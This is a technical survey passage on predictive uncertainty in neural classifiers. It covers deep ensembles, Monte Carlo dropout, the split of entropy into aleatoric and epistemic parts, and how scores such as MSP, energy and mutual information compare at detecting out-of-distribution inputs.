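"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends five networks by default. Random initial weights and random shuffling of the training data were enough to make the networks differ. Training each network on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set made the results worse, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

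Five networks need five times the storage and computation of one, in training and in use. They don't interact, so five machines can train them in the time it takes to train one. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, averaging five networks lowered the error from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten lowered it only to 18.7%. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that even a few extra networks are often impractical when the models are large.

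Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran each input through the network many times with different units randomly switched off, and averaged the results. They also derived this procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which each run represents one draw from the parameter values that remain plausible given the data.

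If a network already uses dropout, Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training or storage, but it takes many runs per input instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots, though 10 gave a reasonable estimate, and the runs can be done in parallel. Their digit classifier applied dropout only just before the final layer, so the earlier layers would need only one pass per input.

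They showed this classifier a handwritten 1 at twelve angles of rotation. It labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For an image in the middle of the series, the softmax probability of a class could take almost any value between 0 and 1 from one run to the next.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that a Bayesian posterior has to depend on the data, but developers often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty once training had converged, but only for one type of network on a small regression problem.

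### Splitting the entropy

Let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$, and $\bar p(k)$ the average over all $M$ members. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k) \log p(k)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. To split the entropy of the average, write the $\bar p(k)$ outside the logarithm as a mean over members:

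$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_m(k) \log \bar p(k)$$

Then replace $\log \bar p(k)$ with $\log p_m(k) - \log \frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}$:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_m(k) \log \frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean member entropy is the usual estimate of the aleatoric part. The last term estimates the epistemic part and is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the members from their mean. It is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between the label and the member. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, this term is the average drop in the label's entropy from learning which member we picked.

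Here are three pairs of members with two classes, in natural logarithms:

| Members | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction, so they have the same total uncertainty. In the first pair, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different class. In the second, both members assign the classes equal probability, as they should for a coin flip. If a single network outputs (0.5, 0.5), we can't tell which of these situations applies.

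The third pair scores close to zero on every measure. If the classes are cat and dog and the photograph shows a frog, its scores stay the same, because they depend only on the members' outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they tested digit classifiers on images of letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Mutual information can be low even when members choose different classes. If two members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it is only 0.02. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that high mutual information requires members that are individually confident, so an unfamiliar photograph that leaves every member unsure gets a low value. This may be one reason why Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that measures of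 disagreement are often not the best OOD detectors.

### Variance, votes and averaged scores

Several simpler measures use the same outputs. One is the variance of each class's probability across members, summed over classes. Another is the variation ratio, the share of members that did not vote for the most popular class. A third averages a single-network score across members, such as the energy or one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

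These measures give the following values for the same three pairs. The energy values hold if each member's logits average zero, and the vote values hold if ties go to the first class.

| Measure | (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.99, 0.01) twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed variance | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of one minus MSP | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| One minus the MSP of the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
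| Mean energy | −1.20 | −0.69 | −2.31 |

For MSP, averaging the members' scores can give a different result from scoring their averaged prediction. In the first pair, each member is 90% sure, so the mean of their uncertainty scores is 0.1, even though the averaged prediction is evenly split.

Mean energy averages the members' energy scores, treating each member as a separate detector whose mistakes the others can partly correct. It does not measure disagreement. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this averaging, rather than disagreement, explains why ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks.

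Variance and mutual information are closely related. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, approximate the entropy by a quadratic around the average prediction and get

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\text{Var}[p(k)]}{\bar p(k)}$$

For the first pair this gives 0.32, against an exact value of 0.368. The approximation is better when the members are closer together.

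The division by $\bar p(k)$ gives more weight to rare classes. Suppose two members give one class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another class 0.02 and 0. Both variances are 0.0001, but the second class contributes 50 times as much to the sum. Without the division, a class with a mean probability of 0.01 could contribute at most 0.0099, however strongly the members disagreed about it. Toure and Stephens also keep the terms separate. In grading eye disease, for example, this shows whether the members disagree about two harmless grades or about a grade that requires treatment.

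### A set of measures for every loss

Hofman and colleagues derive many of these measures from one construction. They choose a loss $\ell$ and treat each member's probabilities as if they were the true ones. The total uncertainty is the expected loss of the ensemble's prediction $\bar p$, averaged over the members. The aleatoric part is the average expected loss when the prediction is instead each member's own probabilities. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, which is the average reduction in loss from learning which member is correct.

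| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $H(\bar p)$ | mean of $H(p_m)$ | mutual information |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2$ | mean of $1 - \sum_k p_m(k)^2$ | summed variance |
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar p(k)$ | mean of $1 - \max_k p_m(k)$ | mean of $\max_k p_m(k) - p_m(\hat y)$ |

Here $\hat y$ is the top class of the averaged prediction. The log loss recovers the entropy split. The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, gives both MSP rows of the previous table, and their difference is the epistemic part. For the first pair, this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

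The zero-one measure is zero whenever all members have the same top class. The average then has that top class too, so each member's largest probability is the one it gives $\hat y$, and every difference in the last cell is zero. For example, two members that predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.45) have a mutual information of 0.17 and a summed variance of 0.10, but their zero-one measure is 0 because learning which member is right would not change the predicted label.

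The zero-one measure ignores confidence, which can be useful in active learning. Hofman and colleagues argue that a label helps most where plausible predictors disagree about the top class. On the image datasets they report, the zero-one measure reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels.

The zero-one measure also captures degrees of disagreement that a count of votes misses. If two members predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), their variation ratio is 0.5, the maximum for two members, but the epistemic part of their zero-one uncertainty is only 0.01.

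### Mutual information as expected regret

Under the log loss, the regret of a prediction $q$ is the KL divergence of the true label probabilities $p$ from $q$. A Bayesian learner doesn't know $p$. It has a posterior distribution over parameter values $\theta$, each with its own label probabilities $p_\theta$, and it predicts their average $\bar p$. If a particular $\theta$ were the true one, the regret would be the divergence of $p_\theta$ from $\bar p$. Averaging over the posterior gives

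$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_k p_\theta(k) \log \frac{p_\theta(k)}{\bar p(k)}\right]$$

This quantity is the mutual information from the entropy split, computed over the posterior instead of the list of members. Under the log loss, the abstention rule of Franc and Paplhám therefore becomes a threshold on mutual information. The same argument with the Brier loss gives the summed variance.

The equality holds on average over plausible truths, so the actual regret at any one input can be higher or lower. It also assumes that the model class contains the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues note that if the class does not contain them, the equality is no longer exact, because the actual regret includes an error that the posterior does not cover.

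Without these assumptions, mutual information and regret can differ widely. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the first pair's average is exactly right, so its regret is 0, even though its mutual information is 0.368. The third pair has a regret of 1.61 but a mutual information of 0.

For the Brier loss, we can work out what the disagreement of an arbitrary ensemble measures:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - p\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar p - p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2$$

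The left side is the average regret of the individual members, the next term is the regret of their average, and the last is the summed variance, which measures their disagreement. Averaging therefore reduces regret by exactly the amount of disagreement. Estimating the remaining regret requires assuming that the truth is like another draw from the distribution that produced the members.

### What a small ensemble leaves out

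Even if the members were true draws from the posterior, a small ensemble would tend to underestimate the mutual information. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the true mutual information is 0.37. Two random draws are identical half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.18. With five draws, the average is 0.30. An ensemble's mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of its size, which is 1.61 for five members, while the entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9. These errors change the ranking of inputs because they vary randomly from one input to another, rather than scaling every estimate by the same factor.

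The members of a real ensemble are not draws from the posterior either. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic uncertainty into three sources: randomness in the training procedure, the chance that different training data would have produced a different model, and the gap between the best available model and the truth. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data and design, so they differ only because of randomness in training.

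To measure how much disagreement an ordinary deep ensemble misses, Jain and Bates (2025, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*) trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of a training set and split the total disagreement into a part from the reweighting and a part from the random seeds. Across four datasets (two of photographs, one of skin lesion images and one of news articles), the reweighting part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the seed part and ranked the inputs similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 to 0.96. These figures imply that it captures roughly half to four fifths of the total disagreement.

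That total still leaves out errors that all the networks share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, fitted a deep ensemble to synthetic data with almost no noise, where the networks had a systematic bias. The members made similar mistakes, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. Each network's errors were counted as noise in the data, which inflated the aleatoric estimate. Jiménez et al. expect the same result with Monte Carlo dropout, because dropout itself biases a network towards certain solutions.

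### Confident agreement far from the data

Ensemble members may not disagree more as an input moves away from the training data, even though the data constrains them less there. In the earlier example with classes "left" and "right", centred on −2 and 2, the correct gap between the two logits is $4x$. Suppose two networks learn this slope but place the boundary slightly wrong, one at −0.3 and the other at 0.3.

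| Input | First member, probability of "right" | Second member, probability of "right" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.9999 | 0.9989 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $x = 6$ | almost 1 | almost 1 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The typical OOD input at 6 has by far the least disagreement. Giving the members different slopes would not help much. With slopes of 3 and 5, the logit gaps at 6 would be 18 and 30, but either gap makes "right" practically certain. Members disagree far from the data only if their logits there favour different classes. This can happen along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, because the slopes in those directions depend partly on the random starting weights.

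The spread of predictions also depends on the network's design. Gal and Ghahramani used Monte Carlo dropout to extrapolate a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The spread kept growing with distance from the data when the network's units had no upper limit on their output, but levelled off when the units saturated. Xia and Bouganis note that demonstrations of growing disagreement tend to use small, low-dimensional problems, and they did not find the same pattern in their own tests on large photographs.

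### More data, less disagreement

Disagreement should also shrink as the training set grows. In the simplest case, a model estimates the probability $p$ of one of two classes from $n$ labels for the same kind of input. The variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, so the approximation of Toure and Stephens gives a mutual information of $1/(2n)$ for any $p$ not too close to 0 or 1. This is 0.01 after 50 labels and 0.0001 after 5,000. Jain and Bates prove that mutual information falls in proportion to $1/n$ for a broad class of models. Their theorem requires that the model class includes the true model and that enough data would identify the parameters, and they concede that both conditions are doubtful for neural networks.

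Li and colleagues argue against detecting OOD inputs by epistemic uncertainty because, with enough training data, the posterior collapses onto one set of parameters and ensemble members stop disagreeing, even though images of new classes still appear. The argument holds when the training data also determine the model's output on those images, but it fails in cases like Young's example from the first section, where more data from region A does not reduce the uncertainty about region B.

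Current networks have not reached this limit. Even with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, Jain and Bates found disagreement between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

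## How well do these scores detect inputs unlike the training data?

The same score can detect OOD inputs almost perfectly on one benchmark and do little better than guessing on another. Its performance depends on how closely the OOD inputs resemble the training classes, which features the network learned and, for an ensemble, how its members differ. Every AUROC below treats OOD inputs as positives and ID inputs as negatives.

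### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

A score computed from the logits measures doubt about the label, so it can mistake ambiguous but familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select these photographs and tested whether scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand used to train the networks. The logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The test is deliberately hard because it uses the ID images that are easiest to mistake for OOD ones, so the result gives little indication of typical performance.

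Classifiers can also give unfamiliar images confident labels. On photographs of striped patterns, every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing. They also trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, and it labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

To see how common such mistakes are, they tested 14 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, the plants and animals of iNaturalist, and a collection of textures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Energy, entropy and the largest logit each accepted over 60%.

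Results vary widely around these averages. On ImageNet-OOD, the four scores accepted between 83% and 86% of the OOD images with the small network ResNet-18, but between 45% and 56% with the largest, the vision transformer ViT-G/14 DINOv2. On textures, MSP accepted 60% of the images on average, and the other three scores accepted about half. Accepting 95% of ID images is also a strict requirement, and a user who can tolerate more false alarms would catch more OOD images.

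Li and colleagues found the same problem with text. They tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of ID test examples. At the same threshold, the logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of examples from a question-answering dataset. SNLI uses the same three labels, so a system that accepts its examples may well label them correctly, which makes the SNLI result less serious than it looks.

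### Features that the network never needed

Scores computed from a hidden layer can fail because the layer lacks the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

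A detector can make errors because its features lack the information to separate ID from OOD inputs, or because they separate them along only a few directions while all the others dominate its distance. To tell these two problems apart, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. They tested it on held-out images and treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error from indistinguishable features. Then they recomputed Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that worked best for the given OOD dataset, and attributed the improvement to the removal of irrelevant features.

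Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, which rises to 0.85 with the chosen directions, and the oracle reaches 0.90. Then irrelevant features account for 0.10 of the total error of 0.25, indistinguishable features for another 0.10, and other causes for the remaining 0.05.

With real ImageNet networks, both kinds of error were large on the harder OOD datasets. For the two vision transformers in this test, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The useful directions differ from one OOD dataset to the next, which makes the problem hard to fix with ID data alone.

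Two existing methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, use the ID features to estimate which directions are irrelevant. They improved detection for the older ResNets but did little for the vision transformers, and sometimes made their detection worse. Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores improved detection on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, because their oracle uses only a flat boundary in the feature space of the last hidden layer. A curved boundary or the features of an earlier layer might separate more of the images. The oracle's performance is still an optimistic guide to what is achievable in practice, because the oracle was trained on examples from the same OOD dataset used to test it.

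### A better fit can detect worse

Using Mahalanobis distance amounts to modelling each class's features as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. A more accurate model of the ID features does not always give better detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, which eventually turns the score into the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. The Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse at each step, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

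Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have unit variance. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with a mean of −100 ranks larger inputs as more likely to be OOD, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible here. The second model does better because its mean is wrong in the direction away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, this model would do much worse than guessing.

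Models that generate images have the same weakness. Li and colleagues added noise to images and scored each image by how badly a diffusion model trained on ImageNet removed the noise. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on textures, which the model often reconstructed accurately although it had never trained on them.

### Isolation forests and local outlier factors

The choice of features matters at least as much for general outlier detectors. Diers and Pigorsch's forests, fitted to softmax outputs, did no better than MSP on average. An isolation forest or a local outlier factor (LOF) fitted to a hidden layer instead is vulnerable to both problems in the oracle test.

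Irrelevant features can weaken both LOF and isolation forests, but in different ways. LOF finds neighbours by distance, and differences along many irrelevant directions can outweigh those along a few useful ones. An isolation forest picks a feature at random for each split. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so if only ten of them distinguished the OOD inputs, a path of eight splits would use one of the ten in about 4% of trees, and the mean path length would hardly change. This calculation is pessimistic because real networks usually spread information over many related features, but it shows why a method that works well on a table with 20 columns may not work on a hidden layer.

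Outlier detectors can even have an AUROC well below 0.5 when OOD inputs produce features close to the centre of the training data. Suppose a feature has the same mean for ID and OOD inputs, but a standard deviation of 2 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs. Any score that rises with distance from the centre then has an AUROC of 0.30. Li and colleagues found such inputs in practice, in OOD classes with low Mahalanobis distances in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score helps separate ID from OOD inputs but tends to rank them in the wrong order, and a developer can't know to reverse it without OOD examples.

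### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, and some of these happen to distinguish new classes. Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on 12 networks of increasing size and found that both kinds of error shrank on ImageNet-OOD, but slowly. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pre-trained on a huge collection of web images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best practical score was well below the oracle. That network dates from 2023, so newer ones may have less error, but the trend is no reason to expect them to have none.

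In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, networks of similar accuracy differed more in AUROC, and their pre-training data mattered. Some of the best had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs, so their training data already included the supposedly new classes. A deployed system would benefit from this too, but the resulting high scores don't measure how well a network detects inputs unlike its training data.

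Training on outliers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "none of these" class. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

They also tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly on outlier images. On CIFAR-10 it improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%, because the network had learned to give less confident predictions on a wide range of unusual images, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly. This is a serious drawback for applications that should keep working on blurred or noisy images.

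### Does more data make epistemic uncertainty useless?

Li and colleagues reject epistemic uncertainty as a signal for OOD detection because it can vanish as the ID data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist (see the previous section). It seems a natural signal because it is supposed to be high where the training data provide little information.

Their experiment used a Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about a network's parameters with a normal distribution around their trained values. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet, fitted a final layer to classify three classes (airplane, dog and truck), and averaged its predictions over that distribution. As the training set grew, the parameter distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

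One reply is that real training sets are finite, and even networks trained on all of ImageNet still disagree. A more important reply concerns ranking. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so disagreement can shrink by a factor of a hundred without any loss of detection, provided that it shrinks equally for ID and OOD inputs. Consider an ambiguous ID photograph and an OOD photograph:

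| | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Total | Mutual information, 100 times the data | Total, 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ID photograph | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.3005 |
| OOD photograph | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

Mutual information ranks the OOD photograph higher with both the small and the large training set. Total uncertainty ranks it higher with the small set but lower with the large one, where total uncertainty is almost entirely mean member entropy. This difference matters for the Laplace experiment because Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. That score should approach an ordinary classifier's as the parameters become certain. The experiment doesn't show that mutual information would have stopped ranking the inputs correctly.

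The argument also assumes that the features are fixed and only the last layer is uncertain. Separately trained networks can learn different features, and may keep disagreeing about a new class long after each network's last layer has settled. So the argument shows that epistemic uncertainty and OOD status are different. How useful one is for detecting the other with the data people have is an empirical question.

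### Five networks or a better score?

Ensembles do improve OOD detection, but in the largest image comparison available here the improvement did not come from disagreement. In 2022, Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, from similar ImageNet classes to frames of colonoscopy video and random noise. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | One network | Five networks |
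|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Mean member entropy | | 0.881 |
| Energy, averaged over members | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Mutual information | | 0.835 |

Mutual information did worse than the simplest score from a single network. On iNaturalist, it reached 0.820, compared with 0.924 for averaged energy. Switching one network from MSP to energy gained about four points without further training, while training four more networks and keeping MSP gained about two. A single network with energy did slightly better than five networks with entropy.

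On the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones, however, mean member entropy scored higher than averaged energy (0.798 versus 0.776). A single network's energy also did worse than its MSP on these classes.

Xia and Bouganis examined why disagreement between ensemble members helped so little. Each member's predictions had high entropy on most OOD images, which keeps mutual information, the measure of disagreement, low. Among images with the same mean member entropy, mutual information was also about the same for ID and OOD images, though slightly higher for textures. It therefore added little to what the members' individual entropies already showed.

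The exception was ImageNet-O, a dataset of OOD images chosen because an earlier ResNet labelled them confidently. Mutual information was the best score there. When every member is confidently wrong, each member's entropy doesn't help detect the input, but the members may still disagree on the label, and mutual information measures that disagreement.

### Members trained to disagree

If ordinary ensemble members disagree too little, one can train them to disagree more. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, did this without OOD data. They added a loss term that rewards pairs of members for choosing different classes on hard training images, with more weight on images the ensemble tends to get wrong. To save computation, all five members shared a frozen pre-trained network and differed only in their last two layers.

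They also proposed a new measure of disagreement. For each class, it takes the highest probability that any member gives, and then adds these up:

$$D(x) = \sum_k \max_m p_m(k)$$

(They divide $D$ by the number of classes, which doesn't change how it ranks inputs.) If every member is certain, $D$ is the number of different classes they choose. When two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), $D$ is 1.8, and when their predictions are identical, it is 1.

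With ImageNet as the ID data, the AUROCs for the diversified ensembles were:

| Score | Mildly corrupted ImageNet | Strongly corrupted ImageNet | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Averaged energy | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| $D$ | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Mutual information's poor result in the top row is hard to reconcile with the bottom row. Both $D$ and mutual information are high when members put their probability on different classes, and both are at their minimum when all members agree, so 0.98 for $D$ and 0.59 for mutual information would not be expected on the same ensemble. In the same comparison, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mean member entropy had AUROCs within 0.001 of each other, as if the members hardly disagreed. The scores may come from ensembles trained with different penalty strengths.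 Without an explanation, the top row is weak evidence about mutual information in general.

When the ensemble members differed only in their random seeds, $D$ had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.63 on all four datasets, while the MSP of the averaged prediction reached 0.96 on iNaturalist. Members that share a frozen network receive the same features from it, and retraining two layers from another seed changes little. Rubinstein and colleagues found that the five members predicted an average of 1.05 different top classes per image on ordinary ImageNet images and 1.23 on OpenImages. The diversified ensemble that detected new classes best averaged 1.36 on ordinary images, 4.11 on OpenImages and 4.68 on iNaturalist.

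This diversity reduced accuracy. The seeds-only ensemble classified 85.5% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 82.9% for the ensemble that was best at detecting new classes and 1% for the ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images. The last ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.89 on strong corruptions, but it could only be used as a detector alongside a separate classifier.

### Tests where disagreement does well

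Hofman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025 and recommended mutual information for OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and ensembles of five networks, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860 on CIFAR-100, 0.856 on photographs of places and 0.872 on house numbers. The AUROC was about 0.01 lower for summed variance and about 0.10 lower for the zero-one measure of disagreement, probably because the zero-one measure gives many ID and OOD images the same score of zero.

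Mutual information also ranked first with other networks, and with Monte Carlo dropout or Laplace approximations in place of ensembles, but the order of the other two measures sometimes changed. Detection performance varied a lot. For an ImageNet network, mutual information scored 0.97 to 0.99 on house numbers but 0.71 to 0.79 on ImageNet-O. With dropout, summed variance scored only 0.58 on the house numbers, compared with 0.86 for the zero-one measure. This is probably because a network that spreads its probability over a thousand classes gives each one very little, so the variances are tiny. Mutual information in effect divides each variance by the mean probability, which corrects for their small size.

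Hofman and colleagues tested only epistemic measures in these OOD tests, not MSP, energy or total entropy. Their results therefore show which measure of disagreement to use, but not whether to use disagreement at all. They add that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift and cite Li and colleagues as a reason for caution.

A stronger case comes from data tables. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, studied problems whose classes have a natural order, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent. They used 23 small datasets and took the OOD rows from an unrelated table about songs. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and, separately, ten sets of gradient-boosted decision trees. Averaging their AUROCs for the standard entropy-based measures over the 23 datasets gives:

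| Ensemble | Mean member entropy | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

For the neural networks, mutual information beat total entropy on every dataset. The figure of 0.06 reflects the reason, which is that each member is far more confident on the OOD rows than on the ID rows. These networks continue their trends beyond the training data, so a row of extreme values gets extreme logits and a very confident prediction. This lowers total entropy as well. Only the disagreement between members, which mutual information measures, is higher on the OOD rows, and not always. On a thyroid dataset, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.17.

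Reversing the mean member entropy would have given an average of 0.94, much better than mutual information. But reversal would not work as a general rule, because it would give only 0.42 for the trees.

Trees behave differently because they don't extrapolate. A row outside the training range falls into an existing cell at the edge of that range, as it would in an isolation forest. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that these cells often contain a mix of labels, which makes each member less confident. Member entropy then helps detect such rows. Mutual information was the best of the three measures on only 16 of the 23 datasets, and on a breast cancer dataset it scored 0.38, against 0.87 for mean member entropy.

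### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different baselines. The best of three epistemic measures can still be worse than energy, and the CIFAR-10 results of Hofman and colleagues don't rule this out. In earlier work by others, the MSP of a single network averaged about 0.9 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. That work used different OOD datasets and networks, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no obvious advantage for mutual information.

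The rest depends largely on how confident the individual members are on OOD inputs. When each member has low confidence on unfamiliar images, as with most of the ImageNet-scale datasets, member entropy and energy already detect them, and mutual information is low where it should be high. When each member is confident, as on ImageNet-O or with neural networks on tabular data, member entropy fails and disagreement between members is the main signal left.

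Disagreement also depends on how much the ensemble members can differ. Fully separate networks can differ more than copies that share a frozen network, and trees treat extreme values differently from neural networks. A developer can check some of this in advance, for example by counting how often the members choose different classes on a set of unusual images. Averaged energy is the safer default for images resembling those in the ImageNet tests, while mutual information is the safer default for a small table of numbers and an ensemble of neural networks.

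### OOD inputs and the classifier's own mistakes

An OOD test usually pools all ID inputs, whether the classifier labels them correctly or not. If the classifier has an error rate of $e$ on ID inputs, the AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{right}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for OOD inputs against correctly classified ID inputs, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC for OOD inputs against misclassified ones. For scores that respond to label doubt, $A_{\text{right}}$ can be far higher. The ambiguous ImageNet photographs, with their AUROC of about 0.6, give some idea of how hard it is to separate OOD images from ID images that are difficult to label.

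The example with classes "left" and "right", centred on −2 and 2, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the OOD inputs have a mean of 0, midway between the classes. One minus MSP then ranks inputs in the best possible order for OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC is 0.87 against correctly classified ID inputs but 0.27 against misclassified ones. Most ID mistakes lie just across the boundary, closer to zero than a typical OOD input, so they would get higher scores even if the probabilities were estimated better.

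When the OOD inputs are at 6 instead, the density ratio separates them almost perfectly from both correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs. The overlap in scores between OOD inputs and misclassified ID inputs therefore depends on where the OOD inputs lie and whether the score responds to uncertainty about the label.

The weighted average also suggests another reason why more accurate networks look like better OOD detectors. Suppose $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.90 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.55. If the error rate falls from 30% to 10% and both values stay the same, the overall AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.87 because there are fewer misclassified ID images to confuse with OOD images, even though the score is no better at separating OOD images from either group. This may explain some of the rise in AUROC with ImageNet accuracy across the 54 networks.

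## Which scores rank a classifier's mistakes best?

For image classifiers, scores computed from the softmax probabilities usually rank mistakes best, and plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) is hard to beat. The evidence for text classifiers is more mixed. Unless otherwise noted in a table, every AUROC below is computed with wrong predictions as positives, right predictions as negatives, and no OOD inputs.

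### Ten scores on one text classifier

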